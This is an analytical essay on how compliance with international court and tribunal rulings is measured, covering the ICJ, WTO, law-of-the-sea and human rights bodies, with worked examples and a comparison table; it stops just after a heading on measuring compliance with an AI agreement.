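Schulte lists *Fisheries Jurisdiction* among the four defied judgments, while Mitchell and Hensel count it as two successes, one for Iceland's dispute with Britain and one for its dispute with West Germany. The dispute with Britain ended in 1976, when Britain gave way and accepted an even wider Icelandic fishing zone. A coding rule that treats the end of a dispute as compliance can therefore credit the losing state with complying when the winning state has given up.

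The choice of subject also affects the compliance rate. Schulte's other three defied judgments are not in the dataset because they were about compensation, hostages and the use of force. The 97 percent rate may be a fair estimate for boundary awards, but it does not cover the Court's judgments as a whole. Within the dataset, compliance was high for more than one kind of government. Mitchell and Hensel found that both sides eventually complied in all nine cases between two non-democracies, all five between a democracy and a non-democracy, and 14 of the 15 between democracies.

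### The most recent decade of judgments

Before he retired from the International Court of Justice in 2003, Judge Shigeru Oda predicted that compliance would suffer as more cases arrived without the respondent's current agreement. He expected that a state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction years earlier, in a treaty clause or a general declaration, would object to being sued and then ignore the judgment. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2007) tested this prediction on final judgments after *Nicaragua*, concentrating on those where the winning state had alleged non-compliance. It concluded that the way a case reached the Court was a poor predictor of compliance, and that almost all the decisions had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance".

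"Substantial" compliance is a lower standard than "full" compliance, so Llamzon's conclusion and Paulson's 60 percent can both be right. In 2014, Joan Donoghue, then a judge of the Court, estimated compliance at "perhaps three-fourths", and added that the figure depended on how one categorised various situations.

Webb counted 20 final judgments over roughly the following decade. States fully complied with five, partly complied with four and did not comply with four. Another five imposed no obligation, and two are unaccounted for. States therefore fully complied with 38 percent of the 13 classified judgments that imposed obligations, and at least partly complied with 69 percent. If the two missing judgments also imposed obligations, the rate of full compliance could be between 33 and 47 percent.

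Put next to Paulson's figures, this looks like a steady fall from 80 to 60 to 38 percent. Some of the individual entries are open to argument, though, and not all in the same direction:

- Webb counts Uganda as fully compliant because it paid the first of five annual instalments of $65 million that it owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The other four were due each September from 2023 to 2026, so the first payment did not settle whether Uganda would pay in full.
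- She counts Japan as non-compliant over whaling. The Court had ordered it to end a particular research programme in the Antarctic, which it did, but it then started a new one. Japan arguably obeyed the order and defied the reasoning behind it.
- She also counts a judgment of March 2023 between Iran and the United States as a failure. The Court had left the two governments to agree on compensation, and by October there were no reports of talks. Seven months is a short time when full compliance has typically taken more than two years.

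Other cases are less open to dispute. Kenya rejected the Court's 2021 decision on its maritime boundary with Somalia and said its own claim was still valid. When the Court ordered Colombia in 2022 to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels, Colombia's representatives instead pointed out that the judges had never told the Colombian navy to leave Nicaraguan waters.

The age of the judgments probably explains part of the fall since 2004, and coding choices may explain more of it. Some of the fall may also be real, because the Court has been receiving more contentious cases.

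### When compliance is undone

A state's entry in these datasets can also change from success to failure years after the judgment, because governments, parliaments and national courts do not always agree about obeying the ICJ. In 2012 the Court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims for Nazi war crimes. The Italian parliament passed a law to stop such claims, and a researcher who checked in 2013 would have recorded a success. In 2014, however, the Italian Constitutional Court held that the ICJ's ruling was incompatible with the victims' right of access to justice, and a researcher who checked in 2015 would have recorded a failure. More claims followed, a court in Rome ordered the seizure of German property, and Germany sued again in April 2022. The next day the Italian government set up a fund to pay the victims itself.

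Something similar happened in the United States after *Avena* (2004), in which the ICJ found that American authorities had not told Mexican prisoners facing the death penalty of their right to contact their consulate. It required the United States to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to do this for the 51 prisoners covered by the ruling. The Supreme Court decided that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American law, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín. Webb observes that governments tend to respond to ICJ judgments faster than national courts do, and that in a democracy with judicial review, the courts can later reverse the government's actions.

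Neither problem has been common in cases under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Webb counted 15 final decisions in these cases by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea or by arbitrators. States appear to have complied with all but one, usually quite quickly. The exception is the 2016 award against China over the South China Sea, which the Chinese foreign ministry called null and void. Webb suggests that many of these disputes were technical and raised a single issue, such as where a boundary runs or whether a state must release a ship. The convention also lets states choose between several tribunals, which she thinks may make them more willing to accept the result.

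The rate of 14 out of 15 depends on counting some doubtful successes. Russia refused to take part in a case over its seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, and in 2017 the arbitrators ordered it to pay the Netherlands €5.4 million. The two governments announced a settlement two years later. Under the stricter rules used in research on investment awards, the settlement would count as a resolved dispute, and payment would be recorded separately.

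### Provisional measures

The ICJ can take years to decide a case, so it can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights in the meantime. In 1999 it told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona, while it considered Germany's complaint. Arizona executed him, and the United States had not regarded the order as binding. Lawyers had disagreed for decades about whether such orders were. In 2001 the Court held that they are, so counts of compliance with provisional measures often start from that year.

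Schulte had already found the record on provisional measures "far from satisfactory" and in stark contrast to the record on judgments. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) reports that states have complied with the substance of these orders in around 50 percent of cases since 2001. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives the same figure and adds that the rate is declining, as did the lawyer Matei Alexianu in 2023, whom Garay and colleagues quote. These sources may all be repeating a single count, so their agreement is weak evidence that the count is right. Researchers who want to check it can start with the dataset Vosloo compiled for a Leiden University master's thesis, *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024). The dataset covers May 1947 to the end of 2023.

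To interpret the 50 percent figure, a reader also needs to know whether it counts cases or orders. Armenia sued Azerbaijan in 2021 over the treatment of ethnic Armenians, and the Court had issued provisional measures five times by 2024. If a state ignored five orders in one case and another state obeyed the only order in its case, the compliance rate would be 50 percent by case and 17 percent by order. Some orders are hard to score. In 2020 the Court told Myanmar to take "all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. To decide whether Myanmar complied, a researcher has to judge what it could have done as well as what it did.

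It is not surprising that states obey interim orders less often than judgments, because the Court usually issues these orders when the harm is already happening, and they may require a government to stop a war it has chosen to fight. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine immediately, and the Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order at once. Webb cites a Ukrainian official who predicted that Russia would one day have to comply to rejoin the "family of civilised nations". But an order to stop fighting loses most of its value if it is carried out ten years late, whereas a boundary judgment carried out that late still gives the winner its territory. An allowance for delay that is fair to the losers of boundary cases would therefore be far too generous for orders to stop fighting.

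The number of orders has also grown. Garay and colleagues report that the Court issued provisional measures ten times in its first fifty years and eight times in the twelve months to July 2024. They say states have largely ignored the measures in the cases about Myanmar, Ukraine and Gaza. A few active conflicts can therefore greatly affect the compliance rate for recent years.

### The 2026 rule on publishing compliance reports

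The ICJ sometimes orders a state to report on what it has done to carry out provisional measures. Völkerrechtsblog puts compliance with this duty at 100 percent since 2001, twice the rate for the measures themselves. A government can file a report without changing any policy, and the report gives it a chance to argue that it has obeyed. By contrast, most of the reports that states owe to UN human rights committees arrive late or not at all. The Court orders far fewer reports, each from a named state in the middle of a lawsuit.

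Until recently, outsiders could learn almost nothing from these reports, because the Court had published them only in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* cases, in a volume printed in 1975. In December 2025 the Court announced a change to Article 78 of its rules, which took effect on 2 February 2026. The new text states expressly that the Court may require a report by a set deadline, as it already did in practice. It also requires the Court to publish each report, or parts of it, as soon as possible after asking the parties for their views. If a party objects, the Court can decide not to publish.

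The Court acted on the new policy before the rule was in force. On 12 January 2026, at the opening of hearings in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, it released all twelve of Myanmar's reports, almost 1,600 pages in total, together with The Gambia's comments on each. Neither side objected, so it is not yet clear how the Court will respond if a state objects. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the Court has never published written pleadings over a party's express objection, and argues that applying that practice to the reports would defeat the new rule's purpose, because a state that had ignored an order could keep its report secret by objecting.

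The main benefit for researchers is that they will be able to compare a government's own account with other evidence. Each report is part of a state's defence, so it is not neutral. The new rule also gives the opposing state no express right to have its reply published alongside the report, although The Gambia's comments did appear. Publication might lower the filing rate, because a government that was willing to send a confidential report to fifteen judges may be less willing to send one that journalists and prosecutors can read. If the rate falls below 100 percent after 2026, it may be because the duty to report has become more demanding.

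### Trade rulings and appeals that nobody can hear

A WTO member that loses a case must bring the offending measure into conformity with the trade agreements. It can repeal the measure, amend it or replace it with a lawful one. If the winner thinks the new version still violates the agreements, it can ask a panel, usually the original one, to decide whether the loser has complied. The winner may also accept compensation or obtain permission to retaliate, but both are temporary under WTO rules, and neither replaces the duty to change the measure.

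Many disputes end without a clear answer about whether the losing side complied. In 1998 the European Union lost a case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It kept the ban, and the United States retaliated with extra tariffs. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would let in more beef raised without hormones and that the United States would reduce its tariffs. The ban stayed in place, so whether the case counts as a success depends on whether a researcher looks at the settlement or at the original measure.

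Elsig found little systematic research on compliance with WTO law, so there is reason for caution about the compliance rates commonly cited. The best known comes from the trade lawyer William Davey, who reviewed the first decade of WTO dispute settlement in 2005 and put successful implementation at a little over 80 percent. Most of the rulings behind that figure were issued when a losing government could delay a ruling but could not stop it from becoming binding.

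Since December 2019, a government that loses a case before a WTO panel has been able to keep the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. It no longer has them because the United States, which thought the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, blocked new appointments as the existing members' terms ran out. The WTO's membership cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a report appealed to the Appellate Body never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Some members, including the European Union, China and Canada, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States and India have not joined them.

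This can leave the compliance rate unchanged even as the system stops working. Suppose that panels find violations in 20 cases. In ten, the losers accept the report, and nine of them change their policies. In the other ten, the losers appeal into the void. Those ten governments have not technically defied a ruling, because their appeals kept the reports from becoming binding. The rate of compliance with binding rulings is therefore 90 percent (nine of ten), although only 45 percent of the complaints that panels upheld (nine of 20) led to a change of policy. A second-order compliance rate for the years since 2019 should therefore come with the number of blocked reports.

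### Human rights courts and UN committees

A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights can require a state to do up to three things: pay the victim, remedy the victim's situation (for example, by reopening an unfair trial), and change the law or practice that caused the violation. The Committee of Ministers, which is made up of representatives of the Council of Europe's member governments, keeps a case open until the state has done everything required. A case in which the government paid within three months but has still not reformed its prisons after eight years is therefore listed as pending, just like one in which the government has done nothing.

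The Committee of Ministers calls a case "leading" if it reveals a new problem that needs a general reform, and "repetitive" if it arises from a problem that an earlier case revealed. Repetitive cases are much more common. If 300 prisoners win judgments over the same overcrowded prisons, one reform can allow the Committee to close all 300, and the number of cases closed that year will jump. Leading cases are therefore the better measure of whether governments change their laws and practices.

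The European Implementation Network, a group of organisations that campaign for states to carry out these judgments, has found in recent years that between 40 and 50 percent of the leading judgments from the previous decade were still pending. Governments may still carry out a pending judgment, so this figure does not show how many they ignore. If the European Court gave 100 leading judgments a year and states carried out every one after exactly five years, the 500 judgments from the last five years would always be pending. That is half of the 1,000 from the last ten years, even though every state complies in the end. If the Court then gave 200 leading judgments a year for two years, 700 of the last 1,200 would be pending, or 58 percent, although no government had become slower.

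As with investment awards, measuring compliance with every judgment over the same number of years would remove this distortion. Comparing the rates after five and ten years would help distinguish governments that comply slowly from those that never comply.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gives more detailed orders than the European court. A single judgment may require a state to pay compensation, publish the ruling, build a memorial, search for the remains of victims, prosecute those responsible and amend a law. The Inter-American Court supervises each order itself and closes the case only when the state has carried out all of them. *A Radiographic Analysis of Compliance with the Decisions of the Inter-American Court* (Silva Abbott, 2020) lists every judgment up to the end of 2018 and classifies the state's response as full compliance, partial compliance, unfulfilled or pending.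 Because judgments contain so many orders, most cases are likely to spend years in the partial category, whether the state has carried out one order or all but one.

Counting orders instead of cases avoids this. In a 2010 study in the journal *Sur*, Fernando Basch and his co-authors examined individual remedies in decisions issued between 2001 and 2006 by the Inter-American Court and the Inter-American Commission, which handles complaints before they reach the Court. States had complied fully with 36 percent of the remedies, partly with 14 percent, and not at all with the other 50 percent. They were much more likely to have paid money than to have prosecuted anyone. These figures combine the Commission's recommendations with the Court's binding orders, so the rate for binding orders alone may differ.

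The UN treaty committees have the weakest record. After issuing "views", their non-binding decisions on individual complaints, they depend largely on the state and the victim to report what happened. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, calculated in 2010 that states had responded satisfactorily to only about 12 percent of the Human Rights Committee's findings of a violation. The other 88 percent included refusals, but also cases in which the government had not replied or was still in discussions with the Committee. Andreas Ullmann and Andreas von Staden have since built a dataset of the committees' views and states' responses, which lets researchers study these decisions across several treaties.

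### Comparing the records

The Inter-American data strongly support the idea that states pay more readily than they reform. The idea also fits the European system, where a finance ministry can pay in a single step but a general reform may need a new law, a budget and the cooperation of judges or police. In ICJ cases, Nicaragua paid Costa Rica $378,890.59 for environmental damage about five weeks after the Court fixed the amount, while Albania took more than forty years to settle its debt to Britain. Among investment awards, evidence of payment becomes much rarer as the sums grow. The pattern is therefore best supported for modest payments to individuals, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for an award of a billion dollars.

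The gap between final judgments and interim orders rests on the ICJ alone, and no comparable count exists for the other bodies discussed here.

| Record | Period | What was counted | What counted as success | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson | 1946–1987 | ICJ final judgments | Full compliance | Researcher | About 80% |
| Paulson | 1987–2004 | ICJ final judgments | Full compliance | Researcher | About 60% |
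| Mitchell and Hensel | To May 2007 | Awards on territory, rivers and the sea | Both sides accepted the award and carried it out | Researchers | 86%, or 97% after further litigation |
| Webb | About 2013–2023 | ICJ judgments imposing an obligation | Full compliance | Researcher | 38% of those classified |
| Webb | 2004–2020 | Law of the sea decisions | Apparent compliance | Researcher | 93% |
| Völkerrechtsblog | Since 2001 | ICJ provisional measures | Compliance with the substance | Not stated | About 50% |
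| Völkerrechtsblog | Since 2001 | Reports that the ICJ ordered | Report filed | Not stated | 100% |
| Davey | 1995–2004 | WTO rulings | Successful implementation | Researcher | Just over 80% |
| European Implementation Network | Previous ten years | Leading European judgments | Case closed | Committee of Ministers | 50–60% |
| Basch and co-authors | 2001–2006 | Inter-American remedies | Full compliance | Researchers | 36% |
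| Open Society Justice Initiative | To about 2009 | Human Rights Committee views | Satisfactory response | Mainly the Committee | About 12% |

This table cannot be used to rank courts by how often states obey them, because the Inter-American figure is a share of separate remedies and the European figure is a share of whole cases. If each Inter-American judgment contained six orders and states carried out each with a probability of 36 percent, independently of the others, they would complete only about one judgment in 460. If each European judgment required three steps, also independent, and states completed 55 percent of cases, the success rate for each step would be about 82 percent. Real orders are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the choice of unit can change a compliance rate.

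The bodies also differ in what they order. An arbitrator who sets a maritime boundary may require only new charts and fishing licences, while the Inter-American Court may require a government to prosecute its own generals. A court could raise its compliance rate by ordering less, but that would not protect anyone better.

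## What compliance with rulings cannot show

A finding that states obey four out of five rulings does not show that they keep about four out of five of their treaty promises. A compliance rate for rulings measures only how states behaved after somebody detected a breach, sued and won. Most breaches never lead to a ruling, and those that do are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

### From a breach to a ruling

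Suppose states breach a treaty 1,000 times. The numbers below are invented, but real disputes drop out for the same reasons.

| Stage | Cases left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 1,000 | |
| Discovery | 400 | Nobody noticed, or the state hid what it did |
| Formal complaint | 100 | The victim thought a case would cost too much money or goodwill |
| Jurisdiction | 50 | The accused state had not consented to the court |
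| Ruling against the state | 20 | The parties settled, or the complainant gave up |
| Obedience to the ruling | 16 | The state refused |

The second-order compliance rate is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. To calculate the first-order rate, a researcher needs the number of occasions, *N*, on which states could have kept or broken the treaty:

*C* = 1 − 1,000/*N*.

If there were 2,000 occasions, states kept the treaty 50 percent of the time. If there were 100,000, they kept it 99 percent of the time. Neither first-order rate would change if states had obeyed all 20 rulings, or none, instead of 16, because the formula doesn't include the number of rulings or the number obeyed.

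Simmons calls rulings "only the tip of the iceberg" of the compliance problem. She notes that during the Cold War the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided an average of one contentious case a year, while thousands of treaties were in force.

A state can even disobey a ruling without being proven to have breached the underlying treaty. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a body that represents the Crimean Tatars, but Russia kept its ban on the organisation. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, explain that in 2024 the Court found too little evidence that the ban was racial discrimination prohibited by the treaty, but held that Russia had violated the order. On this point, Russia failed at second-order compliance, with no established failure of first-order compliance.

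### How consent affects which cases courts hear

The 20 cases that end in a ruling were not selected at random, and Simmons doubts that they are representative, citing William Coplin's 1968 argument that only governments willing to make concessions are likely to submit to a court. Two governments that jointly refer a boundary dispute to judges have usually decided that they could accept losing. If most cases were like this, their compliance rate would overstate how often governments would comply with rulings in other disputes.

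Of the 105 ICJ cases that Llamzon counts as filed up to December 2004, the two sides jointly referred only 19. In another 75, the applicant relied on consent that the respondent had given earlier, in a treaty or a general declaration. The remaining 11 applications asserted no basis for jurisdiction. Llamzon also found that how a case reached the Court was a poor predictor of compliance. Coplin's argument therefore seems weaker for the ICJ than it first appears.

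But consent can also filter out difficult cases before any dispute arises. A government that fears the ICJ can decline to accept its jurisdiction, whether by declaration or through a treaty clause. In 2005 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Llamzon cites the legal scholar Eric Posner's count of new treaties that gave the ICJ jurisdiction, which fell from an average of 9.7 a year between 1946 and 1965 to 1.3 a year between 1986 and 2004.

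A state that has defied the Court can also withdraw its consent to future cases. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way. In 2005, a year after losing the *Avena* case about Mexican prisoners, it left the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. Such withdrawals can raise the Court's later compliance rate, because the disputes a government is least willing to lose no longer reach the judges.

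Other incentives bring in cases in which compliance is less likely. Saengkrai and Yüksel describe applicants who want an order mainly to put pressure on the other side, attract attention or support a claim elsewhere. Such an applicant may sue even if it expects the respondent to ignore the Court. Saengkrai and Yüksel also cite research finding that weaker states increasingly use the ICJ against stronger ones. A stronger state usually has less to fear from disobeying.

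The need for consent can also change what a case is about, because an applicant has to frame its dispute under a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction. Ukraine had no treaty that would let it sue Russia over the 2022 invasion itself, so it sued under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide to justify the war. Russia's refusal to obey the Court's order to stop fighting counts as noncompliance in a Genocide Convention case, but it is poor evidence of how often states commit genocide.

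### Domestic remedies, settlements and large markets

A person must normally try a country's own courts before taking its government to a human rights court, a requirement called exhausting domestic remedies. If the national courts work reasonably well, they correct many of the simpler violations. The remaining violations are more likely to come from a statute the judges cannot strike down or a practice they are unwilling to challenge. The human rights court would then see harder cases than average, and the rate of compliance with its rulings would understate how readily governments correct violations in general.

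A direct test would compare the violations that national courts corrected with those that went on to an international court. Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Stiansen argues in *Delayed but not Derailed* that judgments requiring new legislation are likely to take longer to carry out, because more people can block a new law and because many Europeans object to an international court overruling an elected parliament. National judges may also be unable to correct violations that only a new law can fix. But the European Court of Human Rights receives many routine complaints too, such as those about slow trials, which a government can often resolve by paying compensation. Requiring complainants to exhaust domestic remedies first therefore probably makes compliance harder in the average case, though by an unknown amount. The requirement has little effect on investment awards, because most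 investment treaties let a company go straight to arbitration.

Settlements probably have a similar effect. A government that expects to lose and intends to obey has good reason to settle early and save the legal fees. The court is then left with governments that are more stubborn, or with disputes in which the law is uncertain. In a study of disputes under the world trade rules, Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found that complainants were most likely to win full concessions if they settled before a ruling.

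In the invented example, the parties settled or dropped 30 of the 50 cases within the court's jurisdiction. If the state ended its breach in all 30, then states ended their breaches in 46 of the 50 cases, or 92 percent. If it ended the breach in none of the 30, the total is 16 of the 50, or 32 percent. The 80 percent rate for rulings is compatible with both. Some governments also refuse to settle because they want a ruling to blame for an unpopular concession, which makes them more likely to obey it.

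In trade disputes, complainants choose their targets partly by market size. A case against a small market can cost as much in lawyers' fees as a case against a large one, so exporters press their governments to bring cases against their largest markets. The United States has been the respondent in about a quarter of all World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes. The economist Chad Bown found that governments were less likely to take part in a dispute affecting their exports if they were poor or had little power to retaliate. WTO compliance rates therefore provide very little evidence about most members, because they mainly reflect the behavior of a few large economies.

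It is hard to say whether this makes the rate too high or too low. Large economies have the lawyers and officials to carry out a ruling, and they benefit from a system in which others comply. But they can also ignore a small opponent with little consequence. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. Arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, too little to put much pressure on the United States, and Congress did not change the law.

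### Judges who expect governments to ignore them

Judges depend on governments to carry out their decisions, and open defiance can damage a court. Judges can reduce the risk of defiance by finding that they lack jurisdiction, ordering less than the applicant wants, or leaving the order vague. In 1955 the United States Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Scholars have argued that the vague order helped local authorities resist for years.

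The European Court of Human Rights traditionally told a state that it had violated the European Convention on Human Rights and let it choose the remedy. More recently, the Court has sometimes named the remedy, such as releasing a prisoner. *Directing Compliance?* (Stiansen 2019) examined whether this helped. Stiansen found 202 judgments with such instructions before June 2016, concerning 143 separate problems, and measured how long the committee of governments that supervises the judgments took to close each case.

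In the raw data, states took an average of 4.4 years longer to carry out judgments with specific instructions, a large difference given that the median time for all judgments was less than three years. This does not show that governments resent instructions, because the Court had mostly given them in difficult cases, which involved several violations, demanding remedies and states with weak bureaucracies. When Stiansen matched 134 cases with instructions to 118 similar cases without them, states carried out the judgments with instructions about 2.3 years sooner.

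The benefit also depended on how well voters, journalists and other institutions could hold the government to account. Where accountability was weakest in the matched data, in Azerbaijan in 2016, instructions made no difference. At the median level, Turkey's in 2004, they saved about 1.7 years. The estimate for Britain in 2012 was 3.7 years, but it is much less certain because the Court seldom gives such instructions to states like Britain.

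Because matching misses unrecorded differences between cases, Stiansen relies partly on the Court's inconsistency in giving instructions in some cases but not in similar ones. Donald and Speck support him in *The European Court of Human Rights' Remedial Practice*. They interviewed judges and officials, describe the Court's approach as "fluid and pragmatic", and report differences of opinion among the judges.

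The Strasbourg judges were more specific in the hard cases, which counts against the idea that judges always retreat when they expect resistance. Simple comparisons of compliance rates can also be misleading, since the apparent effect of the instructions reversed once Stiansen compared similar cases.

Since the ICJ held in *LaGrand* (2001) that its provisional measures are binding, several judges have said that it should grant them more carefully. Saengkrai and Yüksel looked for signs of this caution in all 60 cases up to 2024 in which a state requested provisional measures. They split the requests into 252 items and compared each with what the Court ordered.

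At first sight, the Court became more generous. It granted at least one measure in 39.4 percent of these cases before 2001 and in 66.7 percent afterwards. The caution appears only in the separate items:

- In disputes that involved neither fighting nor a threat to human life, the probability that the Court would grant an item in full fell by about 15 percentage points, and the probability that it would refuse rose by about 30.
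- In disputes over armed conflict, the probability of a full grant hardly changed, while that of a partial grant rose by about 15 points.
- The number of measures that the Court ordered without a request from either side fell from 23 to 10.

Part of the change may be due to the applicants, who asked for an average of 2.8 items per case before 2001 and 5.9 afterwards. A state that asks for more can expect more refusals. Longer requests would not explain why the Court ordered fewer measures on its own initiative. Saengkrai and Yüksel stress that they found a correlation and that *LaGrand* may not have caused the change.

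They did not measure compliance, but their results suggest how caution might affect it. The Court held back most in disputes where obeying would often have been easy, and it kept issuing orders about wars. This would lower the compliance rate for provisional measures. The Court also more often narrowed the subject of a measure or imposed it on both sides, which would raise the rate if governments find such orders easier to accept, as they may. It is not clear which effect is larger, so strategic judges may not always make a court's record look better.

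### How the mix of cases changes the rate

Suppose states obey 95 percent of easy rulings, such as those that fix a sea boundary, and 30 percent of hard ones, such as those that tell a government to withdraw its army. One court hears 40 easy cases and five hard ones. On average, states obey 38 of its easy rulings and 1.5 of its hard ones, so its compliance rate is 39.5 out of 45, or 88 percent. Another court hears 40 easy cases and 30 hard ones. States obey 38 of its easy rulings and nine of its hard ones on average, so its rate is 47 out of 70, or 67 percent. The second court's rate is 21 points lower, although states are just as likely to obey its rulings of either kind.

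If *h* is the share of hard cases, the rate is

*C* = 0.95 − 0.65*h*.

A court's compliance rate can therefore fall over time simply because the court receives harder cases. With these invented figures, an increase in *h* from 23 to 54 percent would lower the rate from 80 to 60 percent, the fall that Paulson reported for the ICJ. The rate could fall even if states were behaving better. If they began to obey 40 percent of hard rulings, the court with 30 hard cases would have a rate of 71 percent, still below the 88 percent of the court with five.

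A researcher can deal with this by reporting separate rates for easy and hard rulings, or by recalculating each court's rate for the same mix of easy and hard rulings. With equal numbers of each, both courts would have a rate of 62.5 percent. As with signs of temptation to break a treaty, she has to choose the signs of a hard ruling, such as the money or territory at stake, before she sees which rulings states obeyed.

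### Awards compared with negotiated agreements

Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel came close to comparing the two kinds of compliance directly. In a 2007 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, separate from their count of court decisions, they studied attempts to settle competing claims to territory, rivers and areas of sea. Some attempts ended in a binding decision by a court or arbitrator, and others in an agreement the two governments negotiated, with or without a mediator. Carrying out a negotiated agreement is first-order compliance, and carrying out a binding decision is second-order compliance. They found that binding decisions were more effective than negotiated agreements at getting both sides to carry out a settlement.

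This result is surprising because both governments had accepted the negotiated terms, while a court often imposes terms that one side did not want. It suggests that estimates of compliance with agreements will be too high if they are based on compliance with rulings, at least for this kind of dispute.

Comparing compliance with court rulings and negotiated agreements does not prove that rulings make states more likely to comply. Governments choose which claims to send to a court, and they may choose those they are ready to give up. They might also have carried out negotiated agreements on the same claims. A court's decision also usually settles the whole claim, while negotiators may agree on part of it and leave the rest to later talks that never take place.

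### Whether a compliance rate measures a court's worth

Some scholars use compliance rates to judge courts rather than states. In the best-known argument of this kind, *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Posner and Yoo (2005) claimed that international tribunals are effective only when they depend on the governments that use them. By a dependent tribunal, they meant one that two states set up for a particular dispute, with arbitrators who know that governments can refuse to appoint them again. Such arbitrators have a reason to reach a result that both sides can accept. Independent judges with secure terms may instead follow their own ideals or the interests of other states, and governments will then ignore them or stop bringing cases. Posner and Yoo's evidence included how often states used and obeyed different tribunals.

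Helfer and Slaughter replied the same year, in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, that this argument had methodological and empirical errors. They pointed out that governments had kept creating independent courts, which would be odd if such courts endangered cooperation. They argued that states set up independent tribunals to make their promises to each other more credible, and keep some control through the rules on appointments, jurisdiction and procedure. They also objected to measuring a tribunal's effectiveness by obedience to its judgments.

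In *International Tribunals*, Andrew Guzman argues that a tribunal's role is to promote compliance with the underlying legal rule, so anyone assessing a tribunal should measure that compliance. Suppose that without any court, states would breach a treaty 1,000 times. One tribunal issues ten cautious rulings and states obey them all, but it deters no other breaches, so 990 remain uncorrected. Another issues 100 rulings, of which states obey only 60, but the prospect of a lawsuit deters 200 other breaches, so 740 remain. The second tribunal does far more to promote compliance with the treaty, even though states obey a smaller share of its rulings.

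Helfer and Slaughter are more convincing about measurement. A tribunal that gives both sides roughly what they would have accepted anyway will have a high compliance rate even if it changes nothing. Their point about the spread of independent courts is less conclusive, since governments may create a court to please voters or allies without expecting much from it. Their reply also doesn't remove the danger that Posner and Yoo described, because a court that most governments defied would soon deter nobody. Like Helfer and Slaughter, Ginsburg (2005) criticizes Posner and Yoo's framework, calling it an incomplete way of thinking about independence and effectiveness in *International Judicial Lawmaking*.

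### Minimal compliance

A government can obey a ruling and change very little. Andreas von Staden's 2018 book *Strategies of Compliance with the European Court of Human Rights* examines how Britain and Germany responded to the Court's judgments. He argues that governments of liberal democracies generally accept that they ought to obey, so they rarely defy the Court openly. Instead they practice what he calls minimal compliance, looking for the response that is least burdensome at home while still satisfying the judgment.

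In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the right to free elections, because it applied to nearly all of them regardless of their crime or sentence. Parliament strongly opposed any change, and governments did not comply for twelve years. In 2017 ministers proposed to keep the law as it was and to make clear that prisoners on temporary release could vote. They expected this to affect up to 100 people, out of more than 80,000 prisoners in England and Wales. The committee that supervises the Court's judgments accepted the plan and closed the case in December 2018.

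A dataset based on the committee's decisions will record this as full compliance, just as it would if Britain had given every prisoner the vote. The entry is defensible, because the Court objected to a blanket ban and left governments a wide choice of replacements. But a series of such entries does not show that a government carries out its treaty duties generously, or that it will apply a judgment's reasoning to similar problems that nobody has yet taken to court.

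### What a ruling does show

A ruling is good evidence of what a rule means for the parties and whether one of them broke it. This may be more useful than any compliance rate to a government that wants to know whether a vague promise covers a particular policy. Other governments can use its reasoning to judge their own conduct, although the ruling does not bind them.

The share of cases that states lose is much less informative. Investors won 44 percent of the decided disputes in the COPIID dataset of investment awards, but this does not mean that states mistreat 44 percent of investors, because companies with no complaint do not sue and those with a hopeless one seldom pay lawyers to pursue it.

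What a state does after losing is evidence of how it behaves once a court has told it to stop. That matters to a negotiator who is deciding whether to ask for a clause giving a court jurisdiction. In the example of 1,000 breaches, the chance that any one breach ended in an obeyed ruling was

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.016, or 1.6 percent.

The 80 percent rate for obeying rulings is only the last of the five numbers, and raising it to 100 percent would bring the result to just 2 percent. If inspectors found 80 percent of breaches instead of 40, and nothing else changed, the result would rise to 3.2 percent. Giving the court jurisdiction over every complaint would have the same effect, and both changes together would raise the result to 6.4 percent. These figures leave out breaches that end in a settlement and those that the prospect of a lawsuit prevents, which may be more numerous.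 Even so, a negotiator whose partner usually obeys courts would gain more from inspectors and a broad jurisdiction clause than from a promise to obey rulings more faithfully.

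## Measuring compliance with an international agreement on AI

No binding treaty devoted to AI had entered into force by late October 2026, so a government negotiating an agreement on AI has no record of compliance with earlier ones to draw on. But it can choose duties whose fulfillment someone can later count, and decide in advance who will look for breaches.

### What governments and companies have promised

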